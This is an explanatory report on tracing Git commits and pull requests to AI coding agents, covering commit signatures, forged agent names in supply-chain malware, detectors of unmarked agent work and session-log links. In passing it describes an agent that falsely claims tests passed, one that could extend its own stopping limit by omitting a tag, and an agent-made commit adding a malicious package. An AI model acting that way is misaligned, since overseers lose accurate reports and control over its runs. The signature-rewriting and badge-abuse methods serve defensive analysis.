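Revoking a stolen key doesn't remove the badge from commits that GitHub has already verified. GitHub's *Persistent commit signature verification now in public preview* explains that GitHub checks a signature when someone first pushes the commit and keeps the result permanently. Previously, old commits could lose their badges when a developer replaced a key or a service failed. But if malware signed a commit with Ana's key on Monday and she revoked the key on Tuesday, Monday's commit would stay "Verified". To spot the problem, a reviewer would have to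 compare the time of the theft with the time of verification, which appears when the pointer is over the badge.

### One signed commit, two identifiers

The signature covers everything in the commit except itself, but the commit's identifier is a hash of everything, including the signature. Ginesin showed that someone without the private key can often rewrite a signature in another valid form. This creates a second commit with the same files, names, dates and message, but a different identifier. GitHub labels both commits "Verified".

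With one common type of signature, called ECDSA, this works because of a symmetry in the mathematics. The signature is a pair of numbers, *r* and *s*. To check it, a program calculates a point on a curve and compares only the point's horizontal coordinate with *r*. If someone replaces *s* with *n* − *s*, where *n* is a public constant, the calculation gives the mirror image of that point, which has the same horizontal coordinate:

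```
(r, s) is valid  →  (r, n − s) is valid too
```

For other types of signature, Ginesin left the numbers alone and changed the data format around them.

This is the reverse of the SHA-1 collisions described earlier, because the same content gets two identifiers. A project that pins a dependency to a commit's full identifier will still fetch the original. The method also has limited reach within a project's history, because changing one commit's identifier changes the parent line of the next commit, which invalidates any signatures on that commit and those after it.

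Ginesin identifies several systems in which the second identifier could cause errors. For example, if a security team blocks a malicious commit by its identifier, an attacker could upload the same content under a new one and still get a badge. According to The Hacker News, Ginesin reported the problem to Git in January 2026 and to GitHub in March, and neither had fixed it when the paper came out in July.

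iter.ca replies that this isn't a real-world problem, because an attacker can't use it to change the files or the message. It finds even the blocklist example far-fetched. A team that had to block one of a developer's signed commits would have good reason to stop trusting that developer's signatures altogether. The post also shows that the trick needs no knowledge of cryptography, since the text format that holds the signature allows edits that have no effect on the check.

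The reply is convincing about the commit's content, which is the same in both versions, but the changed identifier could still cause a minor problem when looking up agent runs. If a company's database linked Ana's commit to a run only by the commit's identifier, a search for the second identifier would find nothing. Storing the tree identifier as well would help, because both versions have the same tree.

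### False names and real ones

Forging a commit is usually much simpler, because an unsigned commit can carry any name. But an attacker can sometimes get a "Verified" badge for a false name too. Holtgrave and colleagues found 4,107 domains in contributors' email addresses that were no longer registered. Someone who registered one of these domains could confirm a former contributor's address on GitHub, upload a new key and make "Verified" commits under that address. The signatures would be valid even though the contributor hadn't made them.

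Attackers have also started using the names of coding agents. JFrog's *IronWorm* (2026) describes malware that steals developers' credentials and uses them to add copies of itself to their projects. It reports 57 malicious commits across nine GitHub organisations. The malware gave its author name as "claude" and wrote a routine message about fixing warnings from a linter, a tool that checks code. It also copied the date of the project's last real commit, so one malicious commit appeared to be about 13 years old, from long before Claude existed.

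JFrog doesn't mention whether these commits had signatures. GitHub probably didn't sign them, since the malware made up the author and date, and GitHub doesn't sign bot commits with custom author information. But the malware may have had access to some developers' own keys, so it could have signed commits with those.

Claude Code doesn't name itself as the author by default, so a reviewer who knew this might have looked more closely. The author name wouldn't have proved forgery, because a team can configure its agents to appear as authors.

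The August 2026 worm that Aguirre examined may have created commits that appeared under Claude's name with a "Verified" badge. Aguirre concludes this because the part of the worm that asks GitHub to create commits contains an author address for "claude", and GitHub signs commits made this way. Wiz's *keyv and cacheable npm Package Hijacked in Supply Chain Attack* (2026) traces the worm to a compromised maintainer's GitHub account and reports that it spread to more than 400 packages.

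The worm could plausibly have obtained the badge, since that needs only a stolen token, but it is less certain that it could have used the name "claude". Aguirre worked from text recovered from the malware and did not trace what it did when it ran. According to Devsy, GitHub sets the author to the account that makes the request, so it is unclear how the worm could have set it to "claude". If Aguirre is right, a rule requiring signed commits would not have stopped the worm.

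In another case, the commit seems to have credited the agent correctly, but the change was still harmful. Pezo (2026), in *Claude adds malware to crypto agent*, describes a commit of 28 February to a cryptocurrency trading program, with Claude Opus listed as co-author. Pezo works for the security company ReversingLabs, which calls the malware campaign PromptMink and links it to a North Korean group. The commit added a package that looked useful and contained no malware, but loaded a second package that stole passwords and other secrets. The attackers could replace the second package whenever someone detected it, while the first kept its good reputation.

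Pezo suspects that the attackers wrote the packages' documentation to appeal to coding agents. Pezo also accepts the co-author line as genuine, and there is no particular reason to think someone forged it. But the line doesn't establish that Claude chose the package. The developer may have asked for it by name, or may have asked Claude only to make the commit. The session log could show whether Claude chose it, but a signature could not. A valid signature would have confirmed that nobody had altered the commit since it was signed, and the malicious dependency was already in it by then.

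### Defences and their limits

Repository administrators can require signed commits on a branch, and GitHub then blocks any commit without a verified signature. This rule would have stopped the fake Copilot commit from June 2025. It would not stop a thief who uses a stolen token to get GitHub's signature, or malware that can use a developer's unlocked key. The signer also doesn't have to be the author. Ana could sign a commit as its committer even if the author line named a colleague, and by default GitHub would still show "Verified".

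Requiring signed commits hinders people as well as agents. *GitHub Copilot and Signed Commits* calls the rule an obstacle for new and occasional contributors to open-source projects. The post describes a decision to drop it in order to use Copilot, on the grounds that code review and automated security tests mattered more. Since April 2026, Copilot users have been able to keep the requirement.

Signatures on an agent's commits may also be lost in the merge. If a maintainer chooses GitHub's "rebase and merge" option, GitHub creates modified copies of the commits and can't sign them for the original committer. A squash merge also replaces the agent's signed commits.

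Ana could turn on *vigilant mode*, an account setting that is off by default, to catch misuse of her name. GitHub would then label unsigned commits under her address "Unverified" instead of showing no label, including any that her own agent made in her name. If someone else signed a commit that named her as the author, GitHub would label it "Partially verified", because the signature wouldn't show that she had agreed to it. The setting does little to protect an agent's name unless the owner of the matching account turns it on. Only 11 of the 55 pieces of online security advice that Holtgrave and colleagues examined mentioned it.

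The platform's activity logs are useful even when all the information in a commit is false. In the IronWorm case, JFrog used GitHub's logs to establish that the supposedly old commits were only a few days old and came from a real developer's account, not from Claude. That account belonged to a victim, so the logs revealed whose credentials the malware had stolen but not who the attacker was. JFrog advises victims to check every repository the account could write to for commits with false dates and for agent or bot names where they don't normally appear.

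## How much agent work carries no mark, and can it be recognised afterwards?

An agent's unmarked commit looks like any other commit by the person whose name it carries. Researchers rarely have an independent record of which commits agents wrote, so unmarked work is hard to count. One large mathematics project is an exception, because agents wrote all of its code and the people who ran them published an audit of the marks.

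### A repository written entirely by agents

*Long-horizon autoformalization of a core theorem underlying MIP\*=RE* (Lu, Deng and colleagues, 2026) describes using agents to translate a long proof into Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step. People set the goals, settled disagreements between the published proof and the formal one, and audited the final statements. Agents wrote all 126,367 lines of Lean. By 24 June 2026 the repository had 2,778 commits, all from agent sessions.

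The team searched the author lines and co-author trailers of those commits for the names of agents:

| Names in the commit | Commits | Share |
|---|---|---|
| An agent on the author line | 464 | 16.7% |
| A person on the author line and an agent in a trailer | 324 | 11.7% |
| Only a person | 1,990 | 71.6% |

Anyone who relied on these marks would find 788 agent commits (28.4%) and wrongly conclude that people had done most of the work. Many agent commits lacked marks because, early in the project, agents ran in terminals on the researchers' own computers, and Git used the identity already configured there. The team set up separate agent identities and co-author trailers only later.

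Much the same happened on the pull request pages. Bots opened all 6,426 threads of inline review comments, and agents using the developers' GitHub accounts posted 782 of the 790 replies. To a reader, those replies would look like a person answering an automated reviewer.

One of the project's safeguards also depended on a mark. Agents that repaired pull requests put a tag in the subject line of each commit, and the automation stopped after five tagged commits in a row. An untagged commit reset the count, so a repair agent that left out the tag would have extended its own limit.

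The figure of 28.4% describes one project and says little about others, because the marks depend so heavily on the agent and its settings.

### What public counts miss

Researchers studying GitHub as a whole have to start from the marks that agents leave. Robbes and colleagues found that more than 40% of projects with some sign of a coding agent had no sign of one in their commits. Often the only evidence is a configuration file or a file of instructions for the agent. Some of these projects may never have used the agent they were set up for. In others, people may commit the agent's work themselves or turn its marks off. The researchers also found instruction files with a rule that the agent must never sign commits.

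The count of agent commits can depend heavily on which mark is used to find them. *Detecting AI Coding Agents in Open Source* (Khosravani and Mockus, 2026) reports 850,157 Claude Code commits from a search of more than 180 million repositories, using data from autumn 2025. Only 28,154 of these (3.3%) had Anthropic's address on the author line. Text in the commit message, mostly the default trailer, identified the rest. The total is a minimum, because the search can't find commits made with the trailer switched off.

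AIDev, a dataset of agents' pull requests used in several studies, contains 814,522 from Codex, but Khosravani and Mockus could trace only 843 commits to Codex. They attribute the gap to squash merges that erase the agent's name. *Agents on the Patch Path* (2026) notes that a squashed or rebased commit carries only the message composed for the merge, which may omit the original trailers.

Codex's commits, though, rarely had a mark to erase. In *Who Finishes the Job?*, Takerngsaksiri, Duong and Barnett (2026) examined commits inside pull requests and found a mark on fewer than 2% of those from Codex. Khosravani and Mockus's census may also have missed some later marked commits, because they searched for "Generated by Codex" and "codex-cli", and neither phrase appears in the co-author trailer that OpenAI's developers added in February 2026.

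The account that opened a pull request identifies only some agents. According to *Reviewing Beyond the Change* (2026), Copilot, Devin and Google's agent Jules use bot accounts. Claude Code and Codex open pull requests under the developer's own account, as Cursor usually does.

### Recognising a commit by its content

A commit without a mark still has a message and code. Horikawa, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Agent or Human?*, tested how well software can use these to recognise an agent's commit. They collected 7,837,946 commits from 1,226 established public projects over three 15-month periods. The last period, from June 2025 to August 2026, contained about 170,000 agent commits, 141,034 of them from Claude Code, and 2.65 million commits that they classed as human.

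The team needed AI marks to label the commits, although the detectors would have to work without them. They identified Claude Code by its co-author trailer, and Copilot, Cursor, Devin and Jules by their author accounts. They left out Codex because these rules don't identify its commits. They labelled a commit "human" if it had no recognised AI mark and didn't come from a known bot.

The researchers then deleted lines containing attributions, generation notices, vendors' templates or links to tools, and replaced any remaining tool names with a placeholder. They trained the detectors on some projects and tested them on others, so a detector couldn't succeed by learning the habits of a particular team.

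They report several measures of success. *ROC AUC* is the probability that a detector gives a randomly chosen agent commit a higher score than a randomly chosen human commit. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. To flag commits, a detector needs a cut-off score. *Precision* is the share of flagged commits that are agent commits, and *recall* is the share of agent commits that the detector flags.

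| What the detector used | ROC AUC | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32 measurements of the message and the change | 0.792 | 0.184 | 0.473 |
| Words in the message and the changed code | 0.859 | 0.332 | 0.497 |
| Words in the message only | 0.859 | 0.320 | 0.534 |
| Words in the changed code only | 0.716 | 0.146 | 0.388 |

Using the code as well as the message didn't improve the ranking. Much of the useful evidence was length. In a typical project, the median Claude Code message had 73 words, compared with 10 for human commits. A detector that used only the counts of message words, changed lines and changed files reached an AUC of 0.789, almost the same as the detector with 32 measurements.

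When the team compared agent commits with human commits of similar size from the same project, programming language and month, the detectors lost most of their ability to tell them apart. For Claude Code, the AUC of the detector with 32 measurements fell from 0.786 to 0.543, barely better than guessing, and that of the word-based detector fell from 0.860 to 0.600. Copilot's commits remained somewhat easier to recognise, with AUCs of 0.692 and 0.737 respectively.

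Using a model that is better at reading code doesn't seem to solve the problem. On a sample of 4,000 commits, OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol reached an AUC of 0.802 after seeing 16 labelled examples, compared with 0.783 for the detector with 32 measurements. CodeBERT, a language model trained on source code, did best, with an AUC of 0.852 when given only the commit message, but its AUC was only 0.589 when given just the code.

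Without its co-author trailer, the leap-year commit in Ana's repository would probably pass as human, because it has a 17-word message and changes two files. A longer message would not prove that an agent made the commit either, since the team found that human messages had grown longer since the period before AI assistants. A detector scored 0.841 at distinguishing agent commits from human ones made in 2023 and 2024, but 0.792 when the human commits were recent. People may be writing longer messages or getting AI to write them, or some of the recent "human" commits may be unmarked agent work.

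### What 1,000 flagged commits would contain

The detector had an AUC of 0.859 but a precision of only 0.332, largely because few of the commits it had to sort were agent commits. Their share of all the commits, called the *base rate*, was 0.059 in this test, or about 6%.

Suppose that the detector flags 1,000 commits. At a precision of 0.332, 332 of them are agent commits and 668 are human. The detector finds about half of the agent commits, so there must have been about 668 in all (the same number as the false alarms, by coincidence). If those make up 5.9% of the total, the detector has sorted about 11,320 commits, of which 10,650 were human:

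```
   668 agent commits × 0.497  = 332 correctly flagged
10,650 human commits × 0.0627 = 668 wrongly flagged

precision = 332 / (332 + 668) = 0.332
```

The detector wrongly flags only about 6% of human commits, but there are 16 human commits for every agent commit, so false alarms outnumber correct flags by two to one. If there were equal numbers of human and agent commits, about 89% of the same detector's flags would be correct.

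Choosing only the most suspicious commits doesn't help much. When Horikawa and colleagues took the 1% of commits that the detector with 32 measurements scored highest, agents had written 31.6% of them, which was only 5.3% of all the agents' commits. They recommend using scores to decide what to review first, and requiring disclosure when a project needs to know who wrote a commit.

Some apparent false alarms may be correct, because the researchers labelled a commit "human" whenever they found no mark. By the same rule, most commits in the Lean repository would count as human. Suppose that 5% of the 10,650 "human" commits in the example were unmarked agent work and that the detector found half of them. About 265 of the 668 false alarms would then be correct, and the true precision would be nearly 0.6. Nobody knows the real percentage, so the published precision might be too low by a little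 or a lot.

There is also reason to expect worse results in practice. The researchers tested the detector on commits from people who had left the marks on, and removed the marks themselves. Horikawa and colleagues caution that this isn't the same as detecting undisclosed use. A developer who removes the trailer may also shorten the message, which would take away the detector's best evidence.

### New agents and later months

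In everyday use, a detector would also have to recognise work by agents that were absent from its training data. To test this, the team left one agent at a time out of training, along with every project in which it appeared. The detector based on numerical measurements had an AUC of 0.702 when Claude Code was left out and 0.706 when Copilot was. The word-based detector, which had done better on familiar agents, dropped to 0.524 and 0.630, so the vocabulary it had learned from other agents was of little use for recognising a new one.

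The cut-off scores transferred even less well. With a cut-off chosen on the other agents, the detector with numerical measurements found only 0.5% of Claude Code's commits. Cursor, Devin and Jules looked much easier to recognise, with AUCs of at least 0.893, but Devin's result is based on 75 commits and Jules's on 313. These agents also write long messages, so a detector trained mostly on Claude Code may have recognised them by message length.

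Performance also varied over time. A detector trained only on commits from June 2025 had an AUC of 0.83 for Copilot in July. This had fallen to 0.61 by May 2026, then recovered to 0.78 in August without retraining. The dip coincided with a fall in the share of Copilot messages containing an "Initial plan" line, which Copilot's pull requests typically leave behind when maintainers squash them. That share dropped from 26.3% in February to 8.8% in April and later recovered. The detector may therefore have relied partly on how maintainers merged Copilot's work, not just on how Copilot wrote.

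Retraining improved detection of Claude Code commits but gave no clear improvement for Copilot. For Claude Code commits made in August 2026, training on data through July raised the word-based detector's AUC from 0.631 to 0.801.

Precision can rise even when a detector has not improved. With the detector and cut-off from June 2025, precision for Claude Code rose from 0.028 to 0.320 over the following months because Claude Code's share of the commits grew from 0.3% to 10.8%, which made a flag more likely to be right by chance. The detector found at most 9.1% of Claude Code's commits in any of those months. A company that tracked its use of agents by counting flags could mistake a change in commit messages or merge settings for a change in use.

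### Telling one agent from another

Studies of whole pull requests report much higher scores. Ghaleb (2026), in *Fingerprinting AI Coding Agents on GitHub*, trained a classifier on 33,580 pull requests from Codex, Copilot, Devin, Cursor and Claude Code. It identified the agent behind each pull request with an F1 score of 97.2%. F1 combines precision and recall, and is high only when both are.

The classifier can't detect undisclosed agent use, although Ghaleb presents the result as a way to do so. Every pull request in the test came from one of the five agents, so the classifier only had to solve the easier problem of telling them apart. It has no human category, so it would attribute a pull request written by a person to one of the five agents.

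The average also covers large differences between the agents. Codex supplied 64.9% of the pull requests, so a program that always answered "Codex" would be right that often. Claude Code supplied only 458, or 1.4%, and the classifier recognised 57% of those.

The study also left the agents' marks in the text, so the classifier may have relied on them. To examine this, *AgenTag* (Ghaleb, 2026) removed trailers, links to tools, vendors' templates and the agents' own names before measuring anything. Removing them changed even features that seem unrelated to attribution. With the marks in place, 84% of Devin's commit messages had more than one line, but without them only 28% did, so a classifier that used this feature could have been detecting the trailer rather than a writing habit.

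The new classifier still recognised most agents from the text of their pull requests and commit messages. These are its F1 scores with and without the marks:

| Agent | With marks | Without marks |
|---|---|---|
| Codex | 0.992 | 0.983 |
| Copilot | 0.985 | 0.971 |
| Devin | 0.945 | 0.878 |
| Cursor | 0.832 | 0.739 |
| Claude Code | 0.717 | 0.446 |
| Average, weighted by number of pull requests | 0.973 | 0.947 |

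Claude Code's score fell most, partly because of how AIDev identifies its pull requests. The agent works under the developer's account, so AIDev can identify them only by their marks, and all 458 contained the co-author line. With that line in the text, the classifier could predict the label from the same words used to assign it. The lower score, 0.446, is the better estimate of how recognisable the agent's style is.

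Agents have different habits even when they do the same task. Copilot began 97% of its pull requests with a commit called "Initial plan", Codex wrote very short messages, and Claude Code wrote long ones with bullet points. These habits work well for telling five known products apart. They are much less useful for telling agents from people, who may also write short messages or long ones. A pull request also contains more information for a classifier than a single commit, since it has a title, a description and often several commit messages.

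Ghaleb also tested agents against people, using equal numbers of pull requests from each group, and reports an F1 score of 0.89. If the errors fell evenly on both groups, the classifier would catch 89% of agents' pull requests and wrongly flag 11% of people's. At the 5.9% base rate from the commit study, only about 34% of its flags would be correct. This is close to the precision Horikawa and colleagues measured, so the two studies disagree less than it appears from their headline numbers.

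AgenTag can also return "none of the known agents". It separated unfamiliar agents from familiar ones with an average AUC of 0.837, which Ghaleb considers good enough for choosing what to inspect but not for deciding who wrote something.

The study also provides direct evidence of mislabelled data. Of the 6,618 pull requests that AIDev lists as human, 334 (5.0%) contained an explicit AI mark, such as a trailer naming an agent. Among the 87 that the classifier gave a probability above 0.9 of being an agent's work, the share was 39.1%, even though the marks were not part of its input. The classifier was evidently detecting real signs of agent work, and some of the unmarked pull requests with high scores may have been undisclosed agent work.

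### Pull requests with more than one author

A correct label on a pull request doesn't show who wrote each part of it. If Ana asks an agent to fix the date parser, rewrites one of the tests and then asks the agent to tidy up, the pull request may contain two commits by the agent and one by her. AIDev would attribute all three commits to the agent.

Takerngsaksiri and colleagues measured how common this is in popular open-source projects. They classified each commit in 3,940 merged agent pull requests by its author account and message. They excluded Codex because so few of its commits have marks.

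| Agent that opened the pull request | Average share of commits by agents | Pull requests with only agent commits |
|---|---|---|
| Copilot | 81.6% | 51.8% |
| Devin | 80.1% | 56.9% |
| Cursor | 72.9% | 54.1% |
| Claude Code | 57.1% | 40.0% |
| All four | 78.8% | 54.1% |

Nearly half of the pull requests contained at least one commit without an agent's mark. The true share of agent work is probably higher than measured, because the researchers counted unmarked agent commits as human. This matters most for Claude Code, whose marks users can turn off. In pull requests that people opened, agents made 0.9% of commits on average, but this figure also counts only marked work.

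Squash merges make the separation harder. If a maintainer squashes Ana's three commits into one, later readers of the main branch can't tell that she wrote the test and the agent wrote the fix. Horikawa and colleagues kept squashed commits in their data, so some of their "agent" commits probably also contain people's work.

People can also shape a change without writing any of it. Horikawa and colleagues cite a study in which developers guided agents and enforced project conventions more often than they edited the code directly. If Ana comments that the parser should reject 29 February only in non-leap years, and the agent makes that change, the new commit carries the agent's name even though the idea was hers.

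The mixing continues after a pull request is merged. In their main analysis, Takerngsaksiri and colleagues looked for later pull requests that repaired a mistake in an earlier one. Their candidates were fixes that changed at least one of the same files within 30 days. Two of the researchers judged a sample by hand, and the language model Claude Opus 4.8 judged the rest. One researcher then rechecked a sample of the model's decisions and found that 90% of the fixes it had accepted were genuine.

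By this measure, 4.5% of agents' merged pull requests needed a fix within 30 days. In projects with work from both agents and people, the odds of needing a fix were 1.62 times as high for agents' pull requests (95% confidence interval 1.10 to 2.39). The agent that opened the original pull request also opened 69.6% of the fixes to agents' work, and people opened 27.4%. Some of that 27.4% may also be agent work, since an unmarked pull request under a developer's account would count as human.

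Other maintenance appears to involve people more. Takerngsaksiri and colleagues cite Sawada and colleagues, who followed 508 agent-generated files and found that people made 83.2% of the commits. The two results are compatible, because most changes to a file aren't repairs of a recent mistake. If Sawada's team also counted unmarked commits as human, their figure would be too high for the same reason as the other figures.

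Even a single commit can contain both human and agent work. Ana might rewrite half of the agent's parser before anyone commits it, and Git would store only the result. Separating her lines from the agent's would require a tool that recorded each edit as it happened.

Without such a record, disputes can be impossible to settle. Horikawa and colleagues describe a pull request to an open-source media player that changed 95 files and added 8,770 lines. The maintainer closed it as likely AI-generated, and more than 240 users endorsed the maintainer's comment. The contributor said AI had provided only autocompletion. The commits carried no agent's mark, which is consistent both with the contributor's account and with an agent having written everything under the contributor's name.

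## Does a session link tie a change to the run that produced it?

A *session link* is a web address in a commit message or pull request description that points to the session log. The media player's maintainer had no such link to check and could only guess how the code had come about from the contributor's description.

GitHub announced on 20 March 2026 that every commit from Copilot's cloud agent would carry a session link in a trailer called `Agent-Logs-Url`. Claude Code uses a trailer called `Claude-Session` and also puts a link in the pull request description. By default it adds these links in *cloud sessions*, which run on Anthropic's servers or the customer's, and in *Remote Control* sessions, but not in an ordinary session in Ana's terminal. Remote Control lets people follow and steer a session from a browser or phone while it runs on their own computer, according to Anthropic's *Remote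 Control*.

Amp, another coding agent, puts a link to its conversation in a commit trailer. Devin and the online version of Codex put the link in the pull request description, which isn't part of the commit. The co-author line that Vaughan describes for Codex's command-line version names the agent but not the session.

### From the commit to the log

Suppose that Ana had given the leap-year bug to Copilot's cloud agent. The commit message would look roughly like this:

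```
Accept 29 February in invoice dates

The parser rejected this date in leap years. All tests pass.

Agent-Logs-Url: <address of the session log on GitHub>
Co-authored-by: Ana Ruiz <ana@example.com>
```

A reviewer who opens the address can read Ana's prompt, Copilot's responses and its changes to the files. According to GitHub, the log also shows the model's reasoning and the tools it used to explore the code, edit it and check the result. It includes some of the preparation too, such as copying the repository and running any setup steps the project defines. If Copilot hands part of the task to a subagent, GitHub collapses that part of the log by default, so the reviewer has to expand it to see the full output.

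The reviewer can now check the claim "All tests pass" against the log, and might find that the agent ran only the date tests or edited the parser again after its last test run. Neither problem would be visible in the changed files or affect the "Verified" badge. The test command's output is better evidence here than the model's reasoning, because the harness records what the command printed, while the model can write that the tests passed without running them.

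Ana's one-sentence prompt may not be the whole request either. Copilot users can send further instructions during a run, and the agent acts on them after it finishes its current tool call. If Ana told it halfway through to leave the other date formats alone, a reviewer who read only her first prompt might mistake the narrow fix for an oversight.

### Who writes the link?

Claude Code relies on the model to write the session link into the commit message, as it does for the co-author trailer. According to Anthropic's settings reference, the software "tells Claude to add the link" by default. The model could therefore leave the link out or copy the address wrongly.

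Models sometimes miss instructions about trailers. *Keep Claude Code out of your commit messages for good* (Clermont, 2026) describes developers who write in their CLAUDE.md file that they want no co-author trailer, but Claude adds it a few hours into a session. That instruction is harder to follow than the one to add a session link, because it conflicts with the harness's default. Still, a model can miss the session link instruction too, so a commit without a `Claude-Session` trailer could have come from a cloud session. Turning the link off in the settings is more reliable than forbidding it in CLAUDE.md, because the harness then never instructs the model to add it.

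GitHub doesn't document which part of its system writes `Agent-Logs-Url`. The service around the model probably writes it, because GitHub promises the link on every commit and almost certainly signs those commits on its own servers. If so, the link doesn't depend on the model to add it.

Anyone can type either trailer by hand. Someone could write a harmful change to Ana's date parser and copy the link from her genuine commit. The link would work, but the log would show a careful agent and passing tests for a different change. The signature on a Copilot commit protects the link from later changes, but on an unsigned commit the reader has only the trailer's text to rely on.

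### Does the log point back?

A copied link is easier to catch if the session log includes the identifiers of the commits made in that session. When an agent commits by running Git in a shell, Git prints a shortened identifier of the new commit, and the harness would normally record that output. A reader could then compare it with the identifier of the commit they are checking.

The platforms mostly make this connection for the pull request instead. With GitHub's command-line program, a reader can find a Copilot session from a pull request's number and print its log. For pull request 123 in Ana's repository, the command would be:

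```
gh agent-task view 123 --repo ana/invoices --log
```

GitHub says this set of commands is still in preview and may change. Anthropic says Claude Code's cloud sessions have a panel that shows the pull request and how many lines the session added and removed.

If a session ran on the developer's own computer, Claude Code can find it without a link in the commit. If the agent opened the pull request with GitHub's command-line program, Ana can paste the pull request's address into Claude Code's list of past sessions to find the one that created it. Anthropic's *Week 18 · April 27* (2026) introduced this search, which also accepts GitLab and Bitbucket addresses. The search covers only the history on her machine, so a colleague who wants to see the log has to ask her.

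Edgee, which sells software for tracking the token use and cost of coding agents, can list individual commits on a session's page, next to the repository and pull requests. This is more precise than linking only the pull request, which may also contain commits made outside the session. If Ana adds her own test to the agent's pull request, the link between the session and the pull request is still correct, but it doesn't show that her commit came from somewhere else.

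The most direct check is to compare the edits in the log with the changes in the commit. This means reading two files for the leap-year fix, but nobody is likely to do it by eye for a change to 95 files.

### Who can open the log, and who can delete it?

Copilot's cloud sessions are visible by default to anyone with access to the repository. On a public project, that seems to include the general public, so Ana should assume that strangers can read her prompts. Users can archive these sessions, which removes them from the list, but can't delete them. Sessions on a developer's own computer are private until the developer shares them, and the developer can delete them. People who receive a shared session can read it but can't change or steer it.

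Such local sessions may still leave the computer. According to GitHub, Copilot's command-line tool stores them on the machine and by default also copies them to the user's GitHub account. Microsoft's Visual Studio Code can do the same, and its *Sync Copilot sessions to GitHub* describes how the editor removes passwords, keys and other secrets before uploading. If Ana later turns syncing off, the copies already on GitHub stay there until she deletes them.

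It is less clear how long GitHub keeps the cloud logs. GitHub called the link in each commit "permanent" when it announced the trailer, but its guide to managing sessions gives no retention period. Microsoft gives a 28-day retention period for prompts and suggestions on Copilot's business plans when people use Copilot outside their code editor, but a separate rule covers the cloud agent's session logs.

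With Claude Code, the user can permanently delete a cloud session and its data. If Ana did this, the link in the commit would stop working, and nobody reading the history could tell whether she had deleted the log to hide something or just to tidy up. If she leaves the session alone, Anthropic reclaims its virtual machine after a period of inactivity but restores the conversation when she reopens the session.

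Anthropic describes sharing a cloud session as a separate step that the user can later undo. A stranger who follows a `Claude-Session` link should therefore not normally see the session unless Ana has shared it, and the same may be true of her colleagues.

| Session | Link in the commit by default | Who can read the log by default | Can the user delete it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copilot, cloud | `Agent-Logs-Url` | Anyone with access to the repository | No, only archive it |
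| Copilot, local | None documented | The user | Yes |
| Claude Code, cloud | `Claude-Session` | Apparently only the user | Yes |
| Claude Code, ordinary terminal session | None | Anyone who can read the files on that computer | Yes |

In July 2026, GitHub's *Copilot agent session streaming is now in public preview* (2026) announced a way for some large customers to collect the prompts, responses and tool calls from cloud and local sessions themselves. It is available to companies that manage their employees' GitHub accounts, and an administrator has to turn it on. With its own copy of the log, Ana's employer could still read it if the page behind the link disappeared.

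Organisations whose contracts with Anthropic require zero data retention can't use Claude Code's cloud sessions, so their commits carry no links to such sessions, however much of the work Claude did.

### Why an address is weaker than a digest

Because the signature protects only the text of the link, someone could remove a failed test run from the log without invalidating the signature on Ana's commit. A digest of the log would expose the edit. There is no sign that GitHub or Anthropic has altered a log this way, but a reader has to trust whoever runs the server, as with any other web page.

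Logs also change in normal use. The commit happens during the run, before the log contains the output of the commit command or anything Ana asks for afterwards. A commit can therefore include a digest of the log up to that point, but not of the finished log. An address has the advantage of still working as the log grows, although a reader who opens it a month later may find a much longer conversation than the one that led to the commit.

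Another option is to put the conversation in the commit. spinellis.gr's *Documenting AI-generated code commits* (2026) proposes a set of lines that list the tool, the model, each prompt and a short response to each. In its example, someone asks Codex for a small space below a title and then for a larger one, and the second response records that the space grew from 10 to 12 pixels. If these lines are in the commit message, a signature covers them and no server has to stay online. Ana's fix would need perhaps four lines, but they would leave out the test output, and a long run could easily produce too much text for a commit message.

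Some developers save the plan instead. In mandel_x's March 2026 Hacker News discussion, *If AI writes code, should the session be part of the commit?*, jedberg described writing a project description, having the AI turn it into a detailed plan, and committing both files with the code. The tree's digest covers those files like any others. They record what the developer wanted, which is often what a later reader needs most, but they can't show whether the agent followed the plan.

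### One run, many commits

A run can last for hours and produce many commits. Suppose Ana's agent fixes the parser, renames a function and corrects the documentation, committing after each change. All three commits would link to the same session. Someone who wanted to know why the function was renamed would have to search a log that was mostly about other work.

The same mismatch can distort figures that software attaches to commits. copilot-session-usage's *Add a Session Cost Trailer to a Commit* documents a tool that writes a Copilot session's cost into the latest commit. Its example shows a total of 232, but the documentation warns that this figure covers the whole session so far, not just that commit. If Ana had made an earlier commit when the total was 100, adding the two trailers would give 332, although the session had cost only 232 and the second commit's share was 132.

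A single change can also draw on several runs. Ana might start the fix in a Claude Code cloud session, then pull the session into her terminal to finish. The terminal gets its own copy of the conversation, and Anthropic notes that later work in that copy doesn't appear in the cloud session. If the session is long, the copy may begin with a summary instead of the earlier messages. If Ana commits from the terminal, the commit has no link by default. If she turns on Remote Control first, the commit should link to the terminal session, which may contain only that summary of the original discussion.

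Copilot avoids this split for sessions in its cloud sandboxes. Ana could start a session at her desk, redirect it from her phone and finish it in a terminal, and GitHub would keep it as one session with its full history.

Automatic repairs can also split a pull request between runs. Claude Code can watch a pull request, respond to failed tests and review comments, and push fixes. If Ana turns this on from her terminal, Claude Code starts a new cloud session for the repairs. Her pull request could then contain an original fix from the terminal with no session link and a small repair from the cloud with one. A reviewer who opened the only link would see the log of the repair and might mistake it for the record of the whole change.

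### What amending, rebasing and squashing do to the link

Amending, rebasing and squashing create new commits without the old signatures, but the session link often survives because it is part of the commit message.

| Operation | What happens to the commits | Signature | Session link |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amending | A new commit replaces the latest one | Git can make a new one with the key of whoever amends | Stays unless someone deletes it |
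| Rebasing (moving commits onto a different parent) | A new copy replaces each commit | Git can make new ones with the key of whoever rebases | Git copies it with the message |
| "Rebase and merge" on GitHub | A new copy replaces each commit | GitHub can't sign for the original committer | Normally copied with the message |
| Squash merge on GitHub | One new commit replaces them all | GitHub can sign the new commit with its own key | Depends on the new message |

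A surviving link can be misleading. Ana might amend the agent's commit to check for leap years in a way she prefers. Git opens the old message for editing, and if she doesn't change it, the new commit still links to the agent's log. That log contains the code she replaced, and any identifier it records for the commit is the old commit's.

Even adding information has this effect. The cost tool described above amends the commit to insert its trailers, so a signed commit would need a new signature. If GitHub had signed the original for Copilot, Ana could sign the replacement only as herself.

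Squash merging is the greater threat to the link. If the maintainer writes a short new message for the merged commit, the link disappears from the main branch. If the new message combines the old commit messages, the link may end up somewhere in the middle. People can still read it, but Git looks for trailers only at the end of a message, so a search for `Agent-Logs-Url` trailers would miss it.

As long as the project stays on GitHub, a reader can usually still find the session through the pull request. GitHub normally puts the pull request's number in the title of a squashed commit, and the pull request still lists the original commits with their trailers. The command shown earlier also finds Copilot's session from that number. Someone who has only a copy of the repository on another platform can't use either route.

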